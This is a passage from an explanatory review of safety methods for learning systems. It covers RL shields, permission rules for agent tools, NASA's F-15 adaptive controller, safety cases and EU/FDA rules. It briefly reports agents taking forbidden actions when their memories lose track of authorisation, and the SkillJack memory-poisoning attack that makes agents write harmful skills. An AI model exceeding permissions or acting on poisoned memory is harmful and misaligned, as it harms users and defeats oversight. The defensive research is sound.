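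| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varied, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

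Neither kind of shield allowed a crash during or after training. In the train and aircraft tasks, the adaptive shield recovered between half and nearly all of the performance lost under the fixed one. In the bridge task, the fixed shield was useless because it could not use new information about the bridge's location. The simulations were designed to satisfy the proof's assumptions, so the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the software works as intended. In most tasks, the error budget also applied to each episode separately, so a budget of one in ten million per episode could add up to a 10% chance of an error over a million episodes.

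Such a shield also takes expert work. The five tasks required 32 proofs. The software could do 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour.

Engineers often don't know the probabilities that a shield needs, and relying on estimates can be dangerous. Suppose a robot has crossed a wet floor 100 times without slipping. The simplest estimate of its risk is zero, but by the 3/n rule the true risk could be about 3%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield for the worst probabilities that still fit the data, with 95% confidence overall. In their experiments, shields that used simple estimates often broke the safety limit when data were scarce, while the cautious shields kept to it. But with very little data, a cautious shield was sometimes impossible to build. The researchers collected the data from a simulator before training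 began, so a real system would need a good simulator or past records.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect the data while the learner is running. But if an action's risk is known only to lie between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks it, so the learner never gathers the data that might show it to be safe. To avoid this, they let the learner ignore the shield and try a random action in 5% of steps, which gives up the strict guarantee during learning.

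Their results vary by task. In a simulation of flight near a gravity well, a learner restrained only by penalties for unsafe behaviour was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, because the rewards outweighed the penalties. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, but the average reward fell from 30.4 to 8.3. In an aircraft task, the shielded learner was unsafe slightly more often than the unshielded one, at 8.3% against 7.3%. The shield had kept it on a familiar but imperfect route because unexplored alternatives looked riskier.

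A shield can fail completely if it doesn't look far enough ahead. In another task, the learner chose between two roads and then followed its choice for 100 steps. With a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead, the learner was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as without a shield. Looking 100 steps ahead reduced this to zero.

Both methods assume that the probabilities stay fixed while the shield learns them. If customers change their behaviour in response to an agent, as in the feedback loops described earlier, old data may no longer give a valid limit on the risk.

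### Permission rules for agents' tools

Developers of language-model agents use a simpler constraint. Ordinary code outside the language model checks each tool call, such as a payment or a deletion, against a permission rule before the call takes effect. Persuasive text from the model therefore cannot change the result.

A list of allowed tools is too coarse for this. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money. Once it is on the list, the agent can send money to anyone. *Progent* (2025) therefore uses rules about the details of each call, and a rule can also set out what happens after a block. *Agentao* (2026) adds a middle option, so that the software can allow a call, deny it or ask a person. For the refund agent, a shop might write these rules:

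- Allow a refund of up to 100 euros if the customer asked for it in this conversation and paid at least that much.
- Ask an employee about larger refunds that meet the same conditions.
- Deny all other refunds.

In the gym incident, a rule allowing the agent to cancel only its own user's bookings would have protected the stranger's place, even though Andrew had not expected the agent to cancel anything.

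Permission rules guarantee less than a shield because they don't model what happens next, so they can allow a call that makes later harm unavoidable. A rule that checks calls one at a time can also allow a thousand small refunds that add up to a large loss. *TraceGrant* (2026) deals with part of this problem by tying each call to a step of the current task, to evidence for the call's details and to a remaining budget.

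Permissions can also combine across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies this problem at the design stage. For example, if one agent is allowed to read customer records and another is allowed to email outsiders, together they can leak the records. In Irregular's experiment, the permissions to train a model and to deploy software combined in a similar way within a single agent.

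If a self-evolving agent can write its own tools, the software should also block each new tool until somebody has written rules for it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that permission to store information does not give that information authority over later actions. In the shop's rules, for example, a stored note that "customers like refunds" must not count as a customer's request. *ToolFence* similarly works out an agent's permissions from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text.

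The rules may also change. Progent can use a logic solver to check whether a new set of rules permits more or less than the old one. Where refusing to act is safe, a release gate could automatically accept changes that only remove permissions and send the rest to a person.

### Harms that are hard to define

All of these methods need a rule that a program can check, but a complete list of harms is unrealistic. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that knocks over a vase in its way. Engineers can penalise that, but they cannot list everything else the robot might damage. A general penalty for any change to the surroundings would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing them too. Engineers could instead compare the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing can be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

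Misleading advice is harder still. A financial adviser can tell the truth about a fund's past returns and leave out its high fees. Whether this misleads a customer depends on what the customer already knows and will conclude, which a shield cannot observe. A rule that every answer about a fund must mention its fees would prevent this omission but not other misleading ones. GPT-4o's flattery raises the same difficulty, because praise that harms someone with a reckless plan may be accurate for someone with a good one. For pricing programs, a price cap is easy to enforce, but it is hard to choose without knowing the competitive price, which Calvano and colleagues knew only because they had designed the market.

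Engineers could train a classifier to recognise misleading answers and have a shield block whatever it flags. They could then prove that no flagged answer reaches a customer, but if the classifier misses one misleading answer in ten, so does the shield. Like a release gate, the classifier also becomes a proxy objective if the learner earns rewards for answers that get through. *VACS* (2026) translates agents' values into formal constraints and uses them to build a shield for each agent. Its guarantees apply to the constraints, so they cover the agents' values only to the extent that the translation is accurate.

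Engineers can sometimes limit the consequences of a harm they cannot define. A bank cannot prove that its automated adviser never misleads anyone, but it can require customers to speak with an employee before moving more than 1,000 euros a day on the adviser's recommendation.

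## A flight programme that used several kinds of evidence: NASA's F-15

NASA's F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System put a component that learned during flight into a piloted aircraft. The programme aimed to reduce the skill and luck a pilot needs to land a damaged aircraft. Research on adaptive control had declined after the X-15-3 crash, according to *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009). The F-15 engineers used a mathematical proof, simulated faults, a limiter, a fallback controller and flight tests, so we can compare what these methods can find in the same kind of system.

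### A network that corrects a model

The flight computers contained a simplified mathematical model of the aircraft, and the network learned to correct the errors that this model caused:

1. A reference model converts the pilot's stick movement into the rotation that a well-behaved aircraft would make.
2. The controller works backwards through the simplified model to find the control-surface movements that should produce this rotation.
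3. It compares the desired rotation with the actual one, and ordinary feedback corrects part of the difference.
4. The network adds a further correction and keeps adjusting its weights while significant errors remain.

The tail surfaces, called stabilators, provide most of the control in both pitch and roll. If one of them jams, a pitch command produces only half the expected effect and also makes the aircraft roll. The network should learn the missing correction from the errors, without any information about what has broken.

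The network is very small. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and the version that flew in 2006 had 23 weights for pitch, roll and yaw together. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the rule that changes the weights:

dW/dt = −G × (Z × B + L × |Z| × W)

Here W stands for the weights, B for the inputs and Z for a learning signal calculated from the tracking error, which is the difference between the desired and actual rotation. The adaptation gain, G, sets how fast the network learns. The error-modification term, L, pulls the weights back towards zero.

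In an invented example with one weight, B is 1, L is 0.5 and Z stays positive. The weight falls to −2, where the two terms in brackets cancel, and stays there however long the error lasts. Without L, the weight would keep falling for as long as the error lasted.

### What the proof left open

Larson and colleagues cite a proof, based on the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. In this method, engineers define a number, V, that measures how far the system is from its desired state, much as a ball's height measures how far it is from the bottom of a bowl. If they can show that V falls whenever the errors are large, the errors can't grow without limit.

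A bound can still be too high for the pilot or the airframe, and bounded weights can keep changing indefinitely. The proof also covers only the controller's equations, not a broken processor that sends a command the equations would never produce. Burken and Larson report that the project tried to verify stability with Lyapunov methods, but the result was "not conclusive". For safety, the engineers instead limited the network's commands, assuming that an extreme one could arrive at any time.

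This was a realistic concern because the network ran on a single processor, whereas the flight computers had four redundant channels. The worst likely fault was a hardover, a command that rapidly moves a control surface to an extreme position and holds it there. The pilots required that switching off the network never change the acceleration by more than 2 g at right angles to the wings or 0.5 g sideways. The engineers also wanted to keep structural loads below 80% of the design limit.

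### From 10.5 g to 2.3 g

The programme's original monitor tracked the aircraft's motion and handed control to the conventional controller if a measurement such as acceleration or roll rate crossed a limit. Larson and colleagues tested it in simulation by inserting a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

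A hardover inserted in roll never triggered the monitor, because the sideways acceleration did not reach its limit. The wider of the monitor's two settings allowed up to 1 g sideways, twice what the pilots would accept. In pitch, a limit low enough to allow for the aircraft's momentum would have interrupted the programme's test manoeuvres, which included turns at 4 g.

The engineers therefore added a floating limiter, which checks the network's commands before they can move the aircraft. It surrounds the current command with a window and applies these rules:

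- Inside the window, the command may change at any speed.
- The window drifts towards the current command, but only slowly.
- If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window. From then on it can change only as fast as the window drifts, the network stops learning, and a timer starts.
- If the command stays at the edge too long, the conventional controller takes over. It takes over at once if the command crosses a fixed outer limit.

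This works because a damaged aircraft needs small, fast corrections to keep it steady and large, slow ones to rebalance it, while a hardover is both large and fast. With a stabilator jammed in its normal position, for example, the pitch window can drift by up to 90 deg/s² each second once the aircraft has settled. The conventional controller takes over when a command has been stuck at the edge of the window for 0.1 seconds, so the command can grow by only 9 deg/s² in that time, although the outer limit is 300 deg/s².

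In the same hardover tests, the floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g. Level flight is 1 g, so this is a change of about 1.3 g, which is within the pilots' limit. Further simulations combined a hardover with damage to the aircraft. In one, the fault affected the canards, small wings in front of the main ones.

| Simulated damage | Floating limiter | Peak normal acceleration | Peak sideways acceleration | Load on forward fuselage, as share of design limit |
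|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty canards | Off | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200% |
| Faulty canards | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |
| Jammed stabilator | Off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g | Over 150% |
| Jammed stabilator | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |

A hardover may do more damage in the middle of a turn than in level flight, so the engineers also varied its timing. They repeated each simulated manoeuvre, moving the fault half a second later each run, which gave 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. If a run exceeded the 80% load limit, they flew that test only if further simulations with recorded pilot inputs stayed within the limit.

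The limiter also restricted the pilots, who could not pull the stick back faster than the window drifted. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the limiter caused no unwanted disengagements in normal flying but a few in aggressive flying. Burken and Larson later counted 14 disengagements.

A more serious weakness is that its settings depended on the type and size of the damage. The settings were tight before the simulated failure, looser for three seconds afterwards, and then changed again. This was possible because the engineers had chosen the failure. In a real emergency, the software would first have to identify what had broken.

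Monitoring the structural loads directly might have avoided some of this tuning. Bomben and colleagues describe an attempt to run a model of the loads on board, but the model needed more memory than the flight control processor had. They later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough anyway.

### Monitoring the learning

The floating limiter checks the network's commands, but not whether the network is learning well. Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) argue in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* that traditional testing and proof can't certify online learners, because those methods rely on assumptions that don't hold for such systems. Several of the same researchers at West Virginia University developed monitors that check the learning as it happens. They tested the monitors on the programme's earlier network, the Dynamic Cell Structure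 network, which learned corrections to estimates of the aircraft's stability and control. The results therefore don't directly apply to the network with the update rule above.

One monitor looks for unfamiliar data. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, used support vector data description, which finds the smallest sphere that contains the data from normal flight. If the sphere has centre a and radius R, a new data point z counts as normal when

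‖z − a‖² ≤ R²

Flight data rarely form a sphere, so the method first transforms them to let the boundary follow their shape. The method needs no examples of failures.

Liu and colleagues trained the detector on 40 seconds of normal flight in a simulator, or 800 data points. They then tested it on two ten-second flights, with a failure halfway through each. In one, the left stabilator jammed; in the other, the right aileron (a control surface on the wing) lost half its area. The novelty score rose after both failures, and rose further for the damaged aileron, the more serious fault. These results are encouraging, but two failures are far too few to estimate how often the detector would miss a failure or raise a false alarm.

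A gust can also produce unfamiliar data. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, distinguish brief disturbances from failures by how unusual the data are and how long they stay that way. The detector also has to be fast. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reduced the growth in computing time from n³ to n^(3/2) log n, where n is the number of data points. Going from 800 points to 8,000 would then multiply the computing time by roughly 40 instead of 1,000.

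Unfamiliar data here usually mean that the aircraft has a problem, which is when the pilot most needs the network. Switching off learning whenever such data appeared would defeat the network's purpose, so Liu and colleagues added stability monitors to check whether learning remained stable on the new data.

These monitors apply Lyapunov's idea during operation. They calculate four numbers, similar to V, from the distances between points in the network's internal map and the matching distances in the data. All four were low before the failures and rose sharply when the failures occurred. After the stabilator jammed, they fell back towards zero within about 50 data points, or 2.5 seconds. They took longer to fall after the aileron damage. The fall means that the network has fitted its new data, but a network can fit its data well and still make the aircraft hard to fly.

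The stability monitors suit a network that learns from each data point as it arrives. For a network that learns in batches, Liu and Cukic's group developed the validity index, which attaches a measure of confidence to each output. Liu found that the index identified regions where the network fitted poorly because data were sparse or learning was inadequate. An engineer could use the index to give less weight to corrections in which it shows low confidence.

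### Better in pitch, worse in roll

Flights with the 23-weight network began in early 2006 and simulated two kinds of damage. One changed how the canards responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth measured the remaining safety margin in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. In the worst case that pilots flew both with and without the network, the controller's response could weaken by 44% before the aircraft became unstable when the network was on, compared with only 18% when it was off.

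However, the weights did not settle, especially when the damage was severe. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, one weight reached its limit and the controller's response became even stronger. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but with a smaller stability margin against fast oscillations, which could eventually shake the structure. The tracking error was a proxy objective, since the network did not measure the stability margin. It would respond to a loss of that margin only once oscillations began.

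The results with a jammed stabilator were worse. Burken and Williams-Hayes had found in simulation that the network reduced both tracking errors and the unwanted coupling between pitch and roll. In flight, two pilots had to hold a precise position beside another aircraft. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report these ratings:

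| Position of jammed stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in both |

The ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft and make its motion worse. Pilot A did not have this problem in roll, so the network's effect depended partly on who was flying.

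Pilot A's improvement from 5 to 3 with the network off shows how such comparisons can mislead. By the second flight, the pilot had got used to the jammed surface and was unconsciously moving the stick diagonally during the task to compensate. If the engineers had compared the first flight with a later one that used the network, they would have credited the network with the pilot's own learning.

To find the cause of the oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. One weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch controls, reduced unwanted pitching but spoiled the roll response. A stronger value for another weight would have corrected the roll response, but the network never learned it. To stop the network from learning too much from small errors, the engineers had given it a dead zone, a range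 in which it ignored errors. The roll errors stayed inside this range even while the aircraft was oscillating.

Nobody specified the oscillation, which arose from the network, the dead zone and the pilot together. It would have counted as harmful emergent behaviour if it had damaged anything, but it happened in a closely monitored test.

### The redesigned network

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found a further cause: one of the network's inputs was the output of the ordinary feedback controller, which depended on the same error as the learning signal. This input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so the input's weight tended to grow in one direction. A delay of about 0.05 seconds between the network and the flight computer also produced errors that no weight could remove. As the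 weight grew, the controller reacted more strongly and began to oscillate, which increased the error and made the weight grow faster. This feedback loop can develop within seconds.

Burken and colleagues replaced this input with the rotation the pilot had commanded. They also gave each axis a single dead zone, used the aircraft's sideways angle to control yaw, and made the weights shrink slightly at every step. Finally, they slowed learning during large commands:

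reduced G = G / (1 + BᵀRB)

The matrix R sets the strength of this effect. With a single input of 3 and an R of 1, the network learns at a tenth of its normal speed. Slower learning matters in abrupt manoeuvres, when even an undamaged aircraft can't keep up with the command and the resulting errors are weak evidence of damage.

With a stabilator jammed in its normal position, the largest roll-rate error in a test manoeuvre was about 14 degrees per second without a network, at least as large with the original network, and 7 with the redesigned one. The average pilot rating for holding position was 4 without a network, 5 with the original and 3 with the redesigned one. These averages come from few ratings, but they agree with the measured errors.

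### What each method could find

The proof shows that the weights cannot grow without limit under any sequence of errors that fits its assumptions, which no number of simulated flights could show. But only the simulated hardovers revealed the overshoot to 10.5 g, and testing for that in flight would have been unsafe. The monitoring studies showed whether the network was still adjusting at a given moment, but only for the earlier network and two failures.

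Only flights revealed the roll oscillation, partly because the simulator's predictions depended on what the pilots would do. When Larson and colleagues later fed recorded stick movements from a flight into the simulator, its results matched the real aircraft's motion very well. Bomben and colleagues also found faults in the simulator itself, which had predicted that the canard failures would be more severe than they were in flight. The mathematical model was then the better tool for finding the oscillation's cause, because engineers could change one weight and leave everything else the same.

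These methods suited the F-15 unusually well because its engineers could define harm in terms of acceleration and structural load, had a detailed model of the aircraft, and had a conventional controller ready to take over. The shop with the refund agent has no comparable model of how its customers will respond.

Even so, Bomben and colleagues admit that the network needed a lot of tuning, which they say contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures. The fallback was also tested under easier conditions than a real emergency. The damage existed only in the flight control software, so when the network disengaged, the pilot got back a sound aircraft. On an aircraft with real damage, disengaging the network could remove the corrections keeping it under control.

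## What developers report and what rules require before release

The F-15 engineers published results in which their own network made the aircraft harder to fly. Researchers who study adaptive software rarely report such failures, so their papers are a poor guide to how often learning components go wrong.

### Mostly success stories

Gheibi and colleagues searched three databases for papers published between January 2003 and May 2020, which gave 6,709 results. They kept the 109 papers that used machine learning in software with an adaptation loop and included at least a basic evaluation. Two researchers screened the same batches of papers, settling their disagreements, until their selections matched. One then screened the rest alone.

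Töpfer and colleagues also scored how well each paper reported its research. Most papers described their problem clearly, but only 18%, or about 20, discussed any limitations of their method. The most common limitation was that the method would not scale to larger systems. Two papers reported that their learner could not handle new situations, and one reported that its learner could not detect sudden changes. The list of reported limitations has no category for harm to users.

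The other 82% may still have had problems. Töpfer and colleagues observe that researchers mostly publish success stories, which can distort a review. Suppose 200 teams add a learning component to their software and it helps half of them. If 80% of the successful teams publish their results but only 20% of the others do, then 80 of the 100 published papers report a success. Even a review that finds all 100 papers would put the success rate at 80% instead of 50%.

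Researchers can also publish a false success in good faith. Töpfer and colleagues' own waiting-time estimator looked useful until they found that a constant guess worked as well. If they had stopped testing before then, they would have reported that the estimator worked.

### What five practitioners described

Interviews can reveal unpublished problems. In October 2020, researchers interviewed five practitioners from Finnish companies for about two hours each. The practitioners had between five and 20 years of industrial experience with machine learning, in fields such as banking, telecommunications and the media. The researchers asked about their experiences before showing them a list of designs from the research literature, so that the list would not shape their first answers.

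Some of the failures the practitioners described started outside the model. On one platform, a programming error gave each user the predictions meant for the previous user. The practitioners also said that a problem could stay hidden until the company noticed that revenue was not rising, particularly when features that worked alone interfered with one another, which is an example of Rushby's missing interaction.

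They described several ways to contain a model's mistakes:

| Design | How it works | What the practitioners said |
|---|---|---|
| Output limits | Ordinary code rejects impossible or forbidden results, such as a negative age | More useful than limits on inputs, but too many limits leave only the answers people expected |
| Distribution checks | Software compares the overall pattern of inputs or outputs with the past | All five brought up input checks without a prompt |
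| Live confirmation | The model predicts something the company already knows about some users, and software compares the two | One had a way of doing this with registered users |
| Competing models | Several models share the traffic, and the most successful get more of it | Two preferred this to other ways of using several models |
| Voting | Several models answer, and software combines their answers | Four had seen it in use |
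| Novelty check | Software flags inputs unlike the training data | One had used it, and valued it mainly for finding gaps in the data |
| Default answer | Software shows something simple, such as the most popular videos, when the model gives no acceptable result | One had used it |

Competing models work like an automatic staged release. A new model starts with a small share of the traffic, and its share grows if it scores well on a measure the software can track, usually something like clicks or sales. If the shop ran several versions of its refund agent this way and measured customer ratings, the version that gave away the most money would gradually get most of the traffic.

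Live confirmation is better suited to software that keeps learning, because the correct answers come from users' profiles rather than the model's earlier outputs, so they don't change when the model drifts. The shop would need a similar source of correct answers, such as a sample of conversations in which an employee decides whether a refund was due.

The practitioners thought many projects lacked such safeguards. They blamed the absence of established methods and a gap between data scientists and software engineers. They also said that raising fault tolerance too early in the design could put customers off. Safeguards that work well in experiments can therefore be missing from the products people use.

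Five interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. If a problem affected one practitioner in five, five randomly chosen practitioners would all be free of it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). These five were not chosen randomly, since the researchers found them through existing contacts. The researchers stopped because the last interviews added little new information, but that might also happen if the interviewees had similar backgrounds. In 2020, none of the interviewees would have been running a language-model agent with a memory.

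### Much on blocking, little on repair

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, the survey published in October 2026, is the broadest overview of such agents. It classifies 683 papers: 579 from its main register, 48 from a supplementary set, and 56 included because the survey cites them. The pool therefore partly reflects the survey's own choice of citations, and its proportions show what researchers have studied rather than which problems matter most.

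The survey found much work on deciding what an agent may store, retrieve and act on, and on containing harm as it happens, but little on repairing what the agent has already derived from a bad update. For example, the shop might delete the memory of a well-rated refund after the agent has summarised several such cases as a rule, saved the rule as a skill and shared it with another agent. The deletion would not change the rule, the skill or the shared copy.

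SkillJack, one attack the survey covers, plants false records that lead an agent to write a harmful skill. Of the attacks that worked through such skills, 80% continued after somebody deleted the records. SkillJack is a deliberate attack, but emergent harm could persist in the same way if an agent writes a skill based on its own misleading experience.

Results on blocking are more encouraging. In one test, agents took forbidden actions in 16.9% of cases because their memories no longer recorded who had authorised what. Storing a label for the source's authority reduced the rate to zero in 350 pairs of cases, without lowering success on permitted tasks. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be nearly 1%. The test also ended with the agent's action, so it did not measure later repair.

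One reason for the imbalance is that an attack needs to succeed only once to make a paper, while researchers who claim a repair must find every derived rule and copy, then let the agent keep learning to see whether the problem returns. Publication bias probably also leads papers on attacks to overstate how often agents fail, because researchers have little reason to publish an attack that failed. Papers on adaptive software have the opposite bias and report too few failures.

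### Looking for hazards with guidewords

Before a release, engineers also have to look for failures that nobody has reported. One established method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed for industrial plants. A team of experts divides the plant into parts and combines each part's attributes with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "early". For example, the team combines "no" with "flow" to consider what would happen if a pipe ran dry.

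*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to learning components in a method called HILLS. HILLS covers the whole system, the process of building the model (such as collecting and labelling data) and the model's internal workings. It adds guidewords such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last for data that an attacker has altered.

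Their example is an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock. With the guideword "no", the analysis goes like this:

1. Choose a part of the system, here the data link from the camera to the image classifier.
2. Combine "no" with the attribute "action". The resulting deviation is that the robot does nothing.
3. Look for a cause. The camera may briefly send no data.
4. Work out the hazard. The current pushes the drifting robot onto an erratic path and possibly into an unsafe area.
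5. Look for remedies, such as a second guidance system that uses sound, or a rule that the robot keeps as far away as possible when it is uncertain.

The team then applies the same guideword to the other levels. At the model-building level it finds "no localisation", meaning that the software fails to estimate the robot's position, and asks whether this could cause "no action". Shared guidewords help the team trace a fault from one level to another, but Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective. If one expert writes "no position" and another writes "invalid position", the team may miss the connection. The paper demonstrates HILLS on a single robot and does not measure how many hazards it finds that an ordinary HAZOP would miss.

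Their list of parts runs from data collection to deployment but has no entry for data that the deployed system itself produces, so a team analysing adaptive software would have to add one. For the refund agent, this part could be the memory. Combining "more" with "refund cases" would then lead the team to ask why the memory might fill up with refunds and what the agent would do as a result. The team could find the problem this way before launch, but only if someone thought to list the memory as a part.

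HAZOP also assumes that hazards start with a deviation from what the designers intended. Smith and colleagues' hazard modes show that a component can do exactly what its training rewarded and still cause an accident, so a team should also examine normal, accurate outputs.

### How a safety case fits together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has to show that the developers have dealt with the dangers listed in the hazard analysis. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds its safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim sets a safety target for the whole system, for instance that it is at least as safe as the people or the conventional system it replaces. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) finds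 the ways the system could fail, and a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of smaller failures, divides the target among the components.

In a hypothetical example, an underwater robot is allowed to hit an obstacle in at most one docking in 1,000. It hits one only if its image classifier misses the obstacle and its sonar also fails. If the sonar fails in one docking in 100 and the two failures are independent, the classifier can miss the obstacle in up to one docking in ten without exceeding that limit, because 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000. But if sediment in the water disturbs both the camera and the sonar, the two failures could coincide in up to one docking in 100. That is ten times the limit, even though each component still meets its own requirement.

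At the bottom of the case, Dong and colleagues estimate the chance that a classifier gets a random input wrong. They weight their evidence by the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose the classifier errs on 0.1% of images from clear water and 2% of images from murky water. If 90% of the images show clear water, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

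If the robot moves to a harbour where half of the images are murky, the rate rises to 1.05% and the claim no longer holds, even though the classifier is the same. Dong and colleagues designed their calculation for models that finish training before use. When a component learns during operation, both the error rates and the operational profile can change.

### Putting a number on confidence

While a system runs, engineers can calculate how likely a claim about it is to be true, rather than treating the claim as settled. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, did this for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline using camera images, and an ordinary controller steers. The claim is that the aircraft stays within two metres of the centreline.

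They call the calculated probability of such a claim an assurance measure. In earlier work on the same aircraft, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), Asaadi, Denney and Pai separated claims about a component, such as the network's accuracy, from claims about the whole system, such as the aircraft's distance from the line. The distinction matters because the aircraft can steer badly even when the network's estimate is accurate.

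A second program calculates the measure for the aircraft by combining the camera image, the network's estimates and the aircraft's recent movement. It gives a probability for each of nine ranges of true position and also forecasts about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would need to leave the runway after crossing the two-metre limit. In one test it gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within the limit. That figure applies to a single moment and does not mean that 95% of taxi runs stay within two metres.

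The researchers reject the claim when the program estimates at least a 30% chance of being outside the limit. The aircraft can then slow down or stop. The industrial partners chose this threshold by judgement, because a stricter one would stop the aircraft too often.

In simulation, the second program was most useful where the network performed worst. The researchers tested one network, trained only in clear weather, at midday under an overcast sky. The network's own estimates revealed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was more than two metres from the line, while the program caught 99%. But the program also wrongly rejected 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within two metres. Asaadi and colleagues had built the program from about 37,000 simulated images, so the results don't show how well it would work on a real runway.

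### Why learning makes a case lapse

Asaadi and colleagues point out that learning in operation can invalidate a safety case that a regulator has already accepted. The case consists largely of evidence about one version of the software, which an update replaces. They suggest that people revise the written argument between missions, while the software updates its numerical confidence during a mission.

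However, the numerical confidence can also become inaccurate. The program on the taxiing aircraft learned how the aircraft's position relates to the estimates of networks that did not change. If a network kept learning, its errors would change, and what the program stated with 95% confidence might no longer be right 95% of the time.

Not all of the evidence expires at once. Engineers can record what each piece depends on, as in this invented case for the refund agent:

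| Evidence | Does it survive a new memory entry? |
|---|---|
| 3,000 test conversations without an unrequested refund | No, because the tests covered an earlier version |
| A rule outside the agent that limits unrequested refunds to 200 euros a day | Yes, if the agent cannot change or bypass the rule |
| A hazard analysis of the agent and its memory | Yes, unless the entry introduces a new kind of data or action |
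| A tested procedure for undoing updates | Only if it also removes rules and skills derived from the entry |

A safety case for software that learns should therefore rely as much as possible on outside limits, such as the cap on refunds, and less on tests that developers must repeat after every update.

### What the rules say

The EU's AI Act directly addresses learning after release, but only in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires developers of these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so Article 15 would apply to the bank whose high interest rates make defaults more likely. The article sets no numerical limit on feedback, and it is less clear whether "biased outputs"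 would include a forecast that only oscillates, like the clinic's.

Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat it after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the system may be released without any outside body examining these planned changes.

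The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The assessments under Article 43 will in practice follow the same timetable, because they check compliance with those requirements.

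In 2022, the US Congress authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance, finalized in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan may include updates that the software makes automatically, but the device must keep its intended use. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

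Such a plan works only if its tests reliably reject bad versions. Suppose a manufacturer may retrain a cancer detector as long as each new version finds at least 90 of 100 cancers in a test set. A version with a true detection rate of 85% has about a 10% chance of passing. If the manufacturer tries 12 such versions, each on new test images, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%. The plan therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, or a larger test.

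Aviation authorities have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in operation. A manufacturer therefore could not use it to certify an airliner network that changes its weights in flight, like the one on NASA's F-15. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn.

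### Forbid, approve in advance or reassess

Regulators can forbid learning after release, approve a range of changes in advance, or require a new assessment of each change.

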